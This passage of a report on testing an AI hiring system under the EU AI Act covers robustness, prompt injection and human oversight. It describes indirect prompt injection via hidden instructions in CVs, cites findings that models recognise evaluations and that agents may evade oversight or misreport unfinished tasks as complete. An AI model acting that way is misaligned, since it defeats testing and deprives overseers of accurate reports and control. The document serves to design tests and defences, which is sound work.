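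Robustness results are best documented for image classifiers. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests classifiers under the same attacks. In 2024, a method called MeanSparse set a record on a standard collection of small photographs. The classifier recognised about 94% of the ordinary pictures, but only 75% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which people barely notice. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the same method reached 62% against attacks half as strong. These classifiers would have fallen far short of a provider's promise of "no loss of accuracy under attack".

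### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A guarantee avoids the weakness of searching, because it covers every change within a stated limit, including ones that nobody has tried. **Randomised smoothing** is one of the few methods that work for large image classifiers. It runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change within a radius of

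R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change, for comparison with R, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

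Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The guaranteed radius is too small to cover some ordinary changes to real pictures. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by one step out of 255, which nobody would see, is a change of √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52, more than twice the radius. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the radius by far more. Yet the guarantee does cover changing one colour value of one pixel by more than half its range, which hardly ever happens by accident. This measure of distance is convenient for the proof, but it poorly describes the changes caused by weather, dirt on a lens or a different scanner.

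The guarantee also covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness. It has a small chance of being wrong because the tester estimates p₁ and p₂ by sampling. The noise also makes images harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by removing much of the noise before classification.

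For text, similar guarantees measure the size of a change by the number of words replaced. But replacing one word can turn "licensed" into "unlicensed", while a rewritten CV can differ in every sentence and still contain the same facts. For the shortlisting system, such a guarantee would be additional evidence but a bad pass criterion. It makes more sense to test for accidents by sampling realistic changes, and to search for attacks.

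### When a language model reads the applications

If the scoring model is a large language model, the provider can no longer divide its inputs into a grid and count the cells, as the designers of the runway system could, because an application can contain any text. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) was an early attempt to link the Act's robustness duty to existing tests of language models. Such tests help a company choose a model, but they do not cover the company's file converter, its prompt or the vacancies the system is used for.

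*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for this kind of product, includes the question of which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness, but the provider has to supply the answer.

The problem is smaller if the language model extracts facts into fixed fields, such as licences and years of experience, and a simpler program scores only those fields. Testers can then check the extraction against the original CV, and the scoring program has a limited set of inputs. However, the system ignores anything the fields don't cover.

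Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the company should score the unchanged applications twice before the layout test. If 12 of 2,000 people lose their place with no change to their applications, random variation may explain a substantial share of the 30 who lose theirs in the layout test. An applicant who loses a place by chance has still lost it, so random variation is no excuse, but measuring it helps the engineers identify what to fix.

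The most important attack here is **indirect prompt injection**, in which someone places instructions in a document that the model later reads, such as a CV. The company can have a team insert such instructions into the applications of unqualified people and count how many reach the shortlist. Testing only a fixed set of known attacks isn't enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but attacks tailored to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

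A test of resistance to attack should state what the attackers knew and how long they had, for example "three specialists with full access to the design, for ten working days". Even then, a result of "no successful attack" describes the attackers' effort more than the system's robustness. A limit on the damage an attack can do is easier to defend. For example, if the model that reads a CV can't see other applications or send messages, tricking it affects one score and little else.

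Defences can also do harm, as when a filter for hidden text catches CVs that might simply have been made with certain templates or accessibility tools. The recruitment checklist rightly includes the effect of cybersecurity measures on the other requirements, and the company can measure that effect by counting how many honest applicants the filter stops in each group.

### When the model recognises the test

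Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues had models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and conversation records came from a test or from real use. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92, though models have become far more capable since.

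A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. But if it handles obviously artificial CVs more carefully than real ones, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct that.

The company can reduce the risk by making its tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work:

- use real applications with small changes instead of invented people called "Test Candidate";
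- send them through the same interface, with the same prompt and in the same quantities as a customer would;
- have the model sort test files from customers' files, and redesign the tests if it does clearly better than guessing;
- repeat the test on recent applications from a pilot customer, without using the results for hiring, and compare the failure rates.

The last comparison is the most informative. If 1.5% of applicants lose their place in the laboratory and 3% do in the pilot, with 2,000 applications in each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have detected that the laboratory run was a test, or the pilot CVs may be messier. In both cases, the laboratory figure is unfit for the technical file. If the rates match, the company has some reassurance, but a model that treats the pilot as a test too would produce the same result.

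### What the robustness standards contain

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main international source on robustness, and it covers only neural networks. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, it divides the methods into statistical methods, formal methods that provide proofs, and empirical methods that rely on experiment and expert judgement. The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods.

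The third part, on statistical methods, comes closest to what the software company needs, but it was still a draft in December 2025. The draft requires a provider to specify its robustness objectives and metrics at the start of a project, and to justify each threshold and fix it before the assessment. The provider must also test individual changes separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations. If it moves the network to hardware that calculates with less precise numbers, it must account for the effect.

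The draft sets no general figures for its thresholds, which depend on the task, the use and good practice. Two of its more mathematical methods, which examine how well the data separate and how sharply the model's outputs curve, are suitable only for comparing models. A provider can use them to show that version 2 is more robust than version 1, but not that version 2 is robust enough.

The original European plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together. DIN's 2025 project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists them as Part 2 of the framework (prEN 18229-2), and AESIA's December 2025 guide still describes that part as the future basis for assessing both. In Portail Qualité's July 2026 list, however, Part 2 covers transparency, and no part covers accuracy or robustness.

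Accuracy and robustness have moved to new projects, which DIN lists as Part 4 (planned as DIN EN 18229-4) and Part 5 (planned as DIN EN 18229-5). Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and their pages don't yet summarize the content. Buyers should be careful during the changeover, because DIN also lists a draft of Part 2 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency.

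Work on a cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN/CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 for public enquiry in May 2026. For each of the five items in Article 15(5), the draft gives measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It also requires tests, including for resistance to poisoning and adversarial examples, and has a section on what the tester should assume the attacker knows. It defines indirect prompt injection as well.

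According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with several others, so it can hardly contain detailed limits for different kinds of system. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify it in the technical file. This flexibility is sensible because defences quickly become outdated, but it leaves the provider to decide what number of successful attacks is acceptable.

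### When Cyber Resilience Act compliance counts

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is the EU's general security law for hardware and software products. A high-risk AI system that falls under both laws can use its compliance with one as evidence for the other. In the European Union's preamble to the 2026 amendments, the rule has three conditions:

- the system must be a product within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act;
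- the product and the manufacturer's processes must fulfil that law's essential cybersecurity requirements;
- the EU declaration of conformity under that law must cover the Article 15 requirement in question.

The last condition limits the benefit. Secure updates and access controls do not stop the system from following an instruction hidden in a CV. If the company's security assessment and declaration leave out such attacks, the company still has to show separately that the system resists them.

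The rule also covers only cybersecurity. Under *Recital 77* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is "without prejudice" to the requirements for robustness and accuracy, so the company still has to run the layout test, however good its security is.

Some systems can't use this route. Medical devices and cars are largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own security rules. Software that customers use only through a website may also be outside it, since the law covers online processing mainly where a product needs that processing to work. If the shortlisting system is purely an online service, the company should get legal advice before relying on this route. The timing is also awkward because the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for hiring systems.

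## Specifying what a human overseer must be able to do

A system that just meets a 90% recall threshold still leaves one in ten qualified applicants off the shortlist. Article 14, on human oversight, particularly targets risks like this, which remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It requires a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer, here the recruiter, must be able to do.

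### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider can adapt it somewhat. The examples below give one possible criterion per item for the shortlisting system, with invented pass marks.

| Ability | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's relevant limits and monitor it | A recruiter gets 12 scored applications and marks those that the instructions say to read in full. There are three. | Marks all three, and at most one other |
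| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | After four weeks of use, a recruiter estimates how many people on a list of 40 are qualified. The provider's own test found about 9. | Estimate of 15 or lower |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A recruiter sees ten pairs of scores and says for each whether the difference means anything. | At least nine right |
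| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | A recruiter adds an applicant whom the system left off and removes one whom it proposed. | Both within two minutes, with no more steps or approvals than accepting the list |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | A program triggers the stop function at 300 random moments while the system is processing applications. | Scoring always ends within ten seconds, no application disappears and no rejection goes out |

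The first four are short user tests. The recruiters should come from several employers, have only the training that customers normally get, and use the release version. If 29 recruiters take a test and all succeed, the company can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such recruiters would succeed, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. A company that expects an occasional failure can plan to test 46 recruiters and allow one to fail.

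The provider's test results largely determine which limits are relevant for item (a). For example, recruiters have to know that few test cases had diplomas from outside the EU. Having recruiters sort applications is a better test than a quiz, because it shows whether they can apply this knowledge. Finding out whether they catch errors on a busy afternoon takes a longer experiment.

Item (b) is the weakest of the five because, read literally, it requires only awareness, which a warning banner might satisfy. The estimate is harder to fake. A recruiter who believes that 35 of the 40 people on the list are qualified trusts the system far too much, even if they have read the banner. The four weeks matter because the Act's wording is "remain aware", and people usually remember a warning best on the day they read it.

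For item (c), the recruiter has to know that a score of 82 isn't an 82% chance of being qualified, and that small differences may be noise. If scoring the same application twice can change the result by up to 4 points, 82 and 80 are a tie. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes the question of how a provider tells employers about candidates whose scores do not differ significantly. The simplest answer is to show them as tied.

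To override a decision under item (d), a person must be able to see it. If the screen shows 40 names and hides the other 160, the recruiter can remove people from the list but can't restore anyone who was left off. The recruitment checklist suggests describing any screen elements that alert users to hidden information, such as a shortened list of candidates. The recruiter also needs time to reverse a decision, because restoring an applicant in the software may be too late once the rejection email has gone out.

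The "stop" button in item (e) must bring the system to a "safe state", which the Act doesn't define. In hiring, a safe state means that no applications are lost, unscored ones are visibly unscored, and a recruiter can continue the review by hand. The recruiter must also be able to use the button without calling the IT department.

Buscemi and colleagues propose two weaker checks: confirming that an operator can take control "at any time during operation" and assessing whether operators can supervise the system. They class both as controls, not tests, so neither requires anyone to watch a user try to do these things. A system might therefore pass even if the button for taking control is buried in a settings menu.

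Tools may also lack basic oversight features. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) used hiring data to examine eight tools that build machine-learning models automatically. Most did not let users override fairness decisions or meaningfully adjust fairness settings, few gave visible alerts, and many had interfaces that encouraged too much trust in the output. The findings are good evidence of missing features but provide little evidence of how recruiters behave, because the tools are not used to review applicants and the interface findings come from structured walkthroughs that simulated non-expert users.

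### Three modes of oversight

The expert group's 2019 guidelines named three modes of oversight. With a **human in the loop**, a person can intervene in every decision. With a **human on the loop**, a person monitors the system and steps in when necessary. With a **human in command**, a person oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether, when and how to use it. The group thought intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. Article 14 doesn't use these terms. It requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves the choice of mode to the provider.

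Speed is the easiest consideration. A system that shuts a gas valve within a second leaves no time for a person to approve the action, so a person can only monitor it. Hiring takes days, which leaves time for any form of oversight.

The number of decisions matters more here. Suppose an employer has 30 vacancies a month with 200 applicants each. At three minutes per application, reading all 6,000 would take 300 hours a month, which removes the reason for buying the system. Reading only the 40 the system proposes for each vacancy would take 60 hours.

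How much risk the employer can take with the rest then depends on how easily errors can be reversed. Wrong rejections are harder to undo than wrong inclusions, but the recruiter usually checks only the proposals, and nobody looks at the 4,800 people left off, who need the review more. Reading a random 5% of them would take another 12 hours a month. With that check, the employer would have a person in the loop for the shortlist, a person on the loop for the rejections, and a head of recruitment in command who can exclude whole types of vacancy.

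If decisions are made too fast for a person to approve and cannot be undone, the first two modes give little protection. The person in command should then restrict the system's use, or the provider should build in hard limits.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) takes the stricter view that an overseer under Article 14 is always "on the loop", meaning able to intervene without being a necessary link in each decision. On this view, a recruiter who has to click "accept" before anything happens is part of the decision process and, in that role, not an overseer. This seems narrower than the Act, since Article 14(4)(b) expressly mentions systems that make recommendations for decisions people take. But the paper makes a useful practical point that genuine monitoring can protect people better than a perfunctory click on every case. An employer can apply this by having someone other than the recruiter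 monitor the overall pattern of decisions.

### What the provider and the employer each owe

Under Article 14(3), the provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the employer to carry out, and must describe them in the instructions for use. Under Article 26, the employer must follow those instructions, assign suitable overseers and monitor the system. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the employer must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

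Article 26(1) requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, which include the oversight measures. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore overstates the gap when it argues that the Act does not oblige deployers to implement the measures that providers specify. However, Article 26(3) leaves the employer free to organise "its own resources and activities" when implementing them, and some of the conditions that matter most for oversight fall under that freedom.

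**Time per case** is one condition that can differ between testing and use. The provider may have allowed three minutes per application in its user tests, while an employer that gives a recruiter half an hour for 40 applications allows 45 seconds each. The Act sets no minimum, but the provider can write one into the instructions, which makes it much harder for the employer to treat time as a purely internal matter. The recruitment checklist supports this with a question about which workload limits are necessary for timely intervention. However, a company that sells its product as a time-saver has little commercial incentive to tell customers how much time to spend.

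**Freedom to disagree** is harder to put into instructions. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have authority, but a recruiter may have it formally while a manager questions every override and never an acceptance. An employer can check for this by counting how often managers asked for reasons after overrides and after acceptances, and how many overrides they undid. It should also keep speed targets out of the recruiter's appraisal, or at least check whether they reduce disagreement.

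*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures that no one in that position could realistically have prevented. A simple protection is a written agreement on what the overseer is responsible for, such as reading the applications, and what the provider is responsible for, such as the score.

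Article 27 requires some deployers to describe how they implement human oversight, as part of an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A private employer filling its own vacancies normally isn't covered.

### How much an overseer has to know

Article 4, which the 2026 amendments changed, is easy to confuse with the human oversight rule. It covers AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, among the staff of providers and deployers of all AI systems. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of literacy, and nobody has to guarantee "any specific level" for any individual.

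Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary competence", and an employer that assigns an untrained recruiter can't defend itself by pointing to Article 4. The change matters more for everyone else involved with the system, such as a hiring manager who sees only the final list. It also matters for recruiters in the short term, because the duties for hiring systems don't start until December 2027 and only the weaker of the two rules, Article 4, applies before then.

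The Act doesn't define "necessary competence" either. The amended Article 4 provides for practical examples from the Commission and recommendations from the Board, the body of member-state representatives set up under the Act, but both concern AI literacy in general. The employer could instead test each recruiter on the tasks the provider uses to find out whether the system lets typical recruiters do the job. The pairs of scores suit this purpose, as someone who guesses has only about a 1% chance of getting nine or more out of ten. The recruiter also needs to know the work, because one who can't tell which licence a nurse needs won't notice that the system has overlooked it, however much they know about AI.

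### The two-person check

Article 14(5) is one of the few provisions in the Act that set a number. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a camera image with a database of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Every action must meet this requirement, so the pass mark is clearly 100%. An assessor can check this because Article 12 requires these systems to log who took part, and the records should show two different names before each action.

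The word "separately" is harder to test. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If they work independently, both confirm 1%, or 5 out of 500. Now suppose that the second checker sees the first one's answer and simply copies it in 80% of cases. The share becomes

0.10 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 8.2%,

or 41 out of 500. The log would contain two names in both situations. A deployer should therefore add its own criterion that the second checker can't see the first answer, which an assessor can confirm on the screen. Even that doesn't make two people independent if the same blurred image misleads both.

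The rule doesn't specify how long the checkers must look, what material they must have, or how good they must be at comparing faces, a skill that varies greatly between people. It also exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. Those are among the most obvious uses of the technology, so the Act's clearest rule on oversight may cover few of the cases that worry people most.

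### Agents that act without review

A recruiter can review a list of scores before acting on it, but a software agent acts without waiting for the recruiter. An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as email or a calendar, with little human input. Suppose the software company adds one that requests missing documents, arranges interviews and sends rejections. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14(4) assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over such systems.

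Nannini and colleagues distinguish review after the fact from real-time intervention and continuous monitoring. They conclude that review after the fact is insufficient for an irreversible action if the action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This conclusion gives a workable rule for approvals when applied to the recruitment agent.

| Action | Can the employer undo it? | Oversight |
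|---|---|---|
| Sort applications into folders | Yes | Review a sample afterwards |
| Ask an applicant for a missing diploma | Partly | Monitor, with a daily limit |
| Send a rejection | Hardly, if the applicant takes another job | Approval beforehand |
| Delete an application | No | No permission to do it at all |

Nannini and colleagues describe a second rule from the Spanish data protection authority, under which an agent without human oversight should not combine processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects people. The recruitment agent combines all three, since anyone can upload a CV with hidden instructions, the files are full of personal information, and a rejection affects the applicant. The company has to add human oversight or remove one of the three.

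Nannini and colleagues argue that a language model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training text or because evasion was rewarded later in training. Telling the agent to ask first is therefore not enough, and they want the limits placed outside the model. In practice, the email tool should send a rejection only if the recruiter's approval has reached it by a route the agent can't use. An inspector can check this restriction directly, which gives far better evidence than an agent's good behaviour in a hundred trials.

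Requiring too many approvals leaves little time for each. If a recruiter has 20 hours a month to approve 4,800 rejections, each gets 15 seconds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists three weaknesses of human approval: it doesn't scale, it may come after an earlier step has already broken a rule, and someone can steer an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. The paper reports no experiments, but the arithmetic above supports the first point. It proposes a policy, enforced outside the agent, that determines when to ask a person for approval and what to show them.

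For the recruitment agent, the simplest remedy is to make the action easier to undo. If the system holds every rejection for a week, the recruiter can read a sample for each vacancy and withdraw the bad ones, instead of clicking 4,800 times. Nannini and colleagues suggest letting the agent continue with steps that don't depend on the one awaiting approval, which reduces the pressure to click quickly. The company should also decide in advance how many requests one recruiter may receive per hour and what happens to a request nobody answers, for which the safe default is refusal.

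*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops the idea of planning oversight before an agent runs. It argues that if reacting to the agent's behaviour is not effective enough, Article 14 obliges the provider to design for advance planning as well. The argument depends on that condition, which is reasonable to assume for an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour.

According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a log can technically satisfy the recording duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. An entry such as "approved, 14:03" has this defect. The log should also include what the recruiter saw on the screen. It should take the outcome from the email server, because agents have reported tasks as complete when they weren't.

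### What is known about the standards

CEN and CENELEC are preparing a European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. According to Nannini and colleagues, oversight was still part of prEN 18229-1 in January 2026, together with logging and transparency, and the working text was confidential. By July, Portail Qualité listed oversight as a separate third part, still under development. The same list includes an international project, ISO/IEC 42105, "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". As guidance, it will probably contain more recommendations than requirements.

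Little is public about either document beyond its title and status, so nobody outside the committees can tell whether they will include a minimum time per case, a user test or any pass mark. Nannini and colleagues expect a standard for Article 14 will have to deal with agents, but they infer this from the law, not the draft. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

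On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

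## Testing whether human oversight catches errors

A user test can show that a recruiter is able to restore a wrongly rejected applicant within two minutes, but the applicant benefits only if the recruiter notices the mistake. Article 14 mostly covers the ability to act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present.

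Yet the article also says that the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. In its guidance, the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Testing oversight in this sense requires counting the system's mistakes and tracking what happens to them.

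### Two rates, and when oversight helps

The **catch rate** is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. The **false-override rate** is the share of correct outputs that the overseer reverses. If an output can be wrong in several ways, an error counts as caught only when the overseer replaces it with the correct output.

Suppose the shortlisting system makes 1,000 proposals, each to accept or reject one applicant, and 100 of them are wrong. A recruiter corrects 40 of the 100, a catch rate of 40%, but also reverses 45 of the 900 correct proposals, or 5%. There are now 105 errors, 60 that the recruiter missed and 45 that the recruiter introduced, so the review made the result slightly worse.

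In general, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *r* the false-override rate. The share of errors after the review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r.

This is lower than *e* only if the review removes more errors than it adds:

ec > (1 − e)r, or c/r > (1 − e)/e.

If 10% of proposals are wrong, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false-override rate for oversight to do more good than harm. The recruiter's catch rate in the example is only eight times the false-override rate. If the system improves and only 2% of its proposals are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 49, so improving the system can make a previously helpful recruiter's overrides harmful.

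The formula gives all errors equal weight, which isn't reasonable for the people the system left off the list. Suppose the system rejects 160 applicants for a vacancy and one of them is qualified. At a catch rate of 40%, the recruiter could wrongly restore only 0.25% of the other 159 before the review added more errors than it removed. But if the company counts a missed qualified applicant 20 times as heavily as an unqualified one on the list, the permitted false-override rate rises to 20 × 0.4/159, or about 5%. The company should use the same weight that it used to set the accuracy pass mark.

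### Better eyes or a lower threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting faint radar blips, explains why the two rates belong together. Wrong proposals look more suspicious to the recruiter on average, but some right proposals look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The recruiter overrides any proposal that seems suspicious enough to exceed a personal threshold. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Benk and Miller (2026) use it to distinguish between an overseer's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold for acting.

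The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(r),

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the recruiter in the example, d′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.39. The first three rows of this table show the same sensitivity with different thresholds.

| Recruiter | d′ | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors left in 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
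| Quick to override | 1.39 | 60% | 12.7% | 155 |
| As in the example | 1.39 | 40% | 5% | 105 |
| Slow to override | 1.39 | 17.5% | 1% | 92 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 2.49 | 80% | 5% | 65 |

A warning banner that makes recruiters generally more suspicious could move them from the second row to the first. Their catch rate would rise by half, but the shortlist would get worse. Giving recruiters more time per application, or a clear view of the evidence behind a score, is more likely to move them to the last row. A criterion that sets only a minimum catch rate can't distinguish these cases. Even a recruiter who reversed every proposal would meet it, with a catch rate of 100%.

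The company therefore needs limits on both rates, or a single limit on the errors left after review. The single limit can be demanding. To halve the 100 errors, a recruiter would need a catch rate of 95% if their false-override rate is 5%, or 68% if it is 2%.

### How to run a test with planted errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows which proposals are wrong, so nobody can calculate the catch rate. A planted-error test solves this by mixing known errors into the overseer's work.

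In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran such a test with an AI system that grades teaching videos. They raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, changing at most three of the ten scores for each video. The changed scores looked exactly like the others. Twelve experts saw the scores and the AI's reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own grades. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

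Making the planted errors **realistic** is the hardest part for the software company. Engineers who invent errors tend to invent blatant ones, such as a nurse without a licence who gets a score of 95. Errors the system has actually made are a better starting point. In the company's accuracy test, the system left 28 of 400 qualified applicants off the shortlists, and those 28 cases can serve as models for further planted errors. The oversight test should include wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, since many overseers look only at the names on the list.

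Each planted error also has to be recognisable from what the recruiter can see. Dong and colleagues dropped 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. Excluding such errors is fair to the overseers, but it makes oversight look more effective than it is. If a quarter of the system's real errors can't be seen on the screen, a catch rate of 80% on the visible ones means recruiters catch only 60% of all errors. The company should report the share of errors it excluded next to the catch rate.

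**The number of planted errors** can be calculated with the usual sample-size formula. Estimating a catch rate of 80% to within 8 percentage points takes about 96 planted errors. If 10% of proposals are wrong in real use, the company needs 960 proposals in total to match that rate. The 864 correct proposals are then enough to estimate the false-override rate to within about 1.5 points, if it is near 5%.

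Making half of the proposals wrong would save time but overstate the catch rate, because people are more likely to miss rare things than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Twelve recruiters could each review 80 proposals with eight errors among them, for 96 errors in total. Because some recruiters are more careful than others, results for errors reviewed by the same person are not independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within each recruiter, the 96 errors are equivalent to about 56 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 8 percentage points to more than 10. Getting back to 8 takes 21 recruiters. Eight errors per recruiter are still far too few to grade individual recruiters, so the result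 describes the oversight arrangement and should not be used in anyone's appraisal.

**Secrecy** matters because people who expect a test look harder for errors. Dong and colleagues reminded their experts to verify and not copy, which probably raised the detection rate above what it would be in ordinary work. Hiding the tests from staff entirely would be wrong, though, and in many countries the employer would have to consult the works council first. Airports use a reasonable compromise in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and the screeners know that this happens but not when. A pilot customer could likewise tell its recruiters that some proposals over the next three months will be tests.

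A real person must never lose a job because of a planted error. The company can use applications from closed vacancies, if it has consent or another legal basis for reusing them, or the software can restore the correct proposal before anyone sends a letter.

**The cost** is mostly people's time. At three minutes per proposal, 21 recruiters need a total of 84 hours to review 1,680 proposals. Preparing 168 usable errors means checking about 224 candidate errors, which adds another 75 hours if two experts each spend ten minutes on every candidate. At an assumed €60 an hour, this comes to about €9,500, excluding fees for designing and analysing the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that testing requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results may not carry over from one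 setting to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the test.

A software company with hundreds of customers can afford this sum once per major version. One test may not be enough, because users' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. The company should therefore test recruiters who have used the product for several months as well as new users.

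### Why logs cannot replace the test

Employers already have data on the share of proposals that recruiters override. In the example, this override rate is 8.5%, because recruiters made 40 right corrections and 45 wrong ones in 1,000 proposals. But other recruiters can have the same override rate with very different results.

| Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals reversed | Override rate | Errors left |
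|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 8.5% | 25 |
| 40 | 45 | 8.5% | 105 |
| 5 | 80 | 8.5% | 175 |

The override rate equals ec + (1 − e)r, where e is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations the recruiter overrides, and r is the share of correct recommendations the recruiter overrides. This is one equation with three unknowns. A 1% override rate could therefore mean that the system is excellent or that the recruiter is accepting its recommendations without checking them.

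The employer can learn more from its logs by having experienced recruiters re-read a random sample of decisions without seeing the system's proposal or the outcome. The sample has to include accepted proposals, because that is where all the missed errors are. If the employer checks only overrides, it learns how many were justified but not what share of the system's errors recruiters catch. Even without this second reading, logs can reveal inadequate review, for example when a recruiter accepts 400 proposals in a row at six seconds each and can't have read them.

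### What happened when researchers gave people wrong advice

Radiology has some of the clearest results, because a biopsy or later scan can show who was right. In an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases with false negatives and 14 with false positives. When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these images less closely, so they were not simply dismissing suspicious findings because of the AI's result.

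Errors were far more common in this test than they should be in a clinic, which should have made the readers more alert. In daily work, they could catch an even smaller share of errors. Experience protects readers only partly. In an earlier mammography study announced by RSNA (2023), the North American radiological society, readers at every level of expertise performed worse when the AI suggested the wrong category. Murphh reports in *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* that accuracy among those with at least 15 years of practice dropped from 82% to 45.5%.

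*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, recommends calibrating the AI's thresholds to account for the harm that false negatives do. The software company can do the same by lengthening the shortlist, because a recruiter is more likely to notice an unqualified person on the list than a qualified one missing from it.

The experts who graded teaching videos did somewhat better. Their agreement ratings separated 26 planted errors from 80 correct scores with an AUROC of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. If suspicion follows the normal curves of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04, and experts who doubted 10% of the correct scores would catch about 41% of the planted errors. The AI's comments still helped overall. On untampered scores, the experts' average distance from the reference grade fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The reference grade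 slightly favors the AI, though, because the researcher who set it had read the AI's comments.

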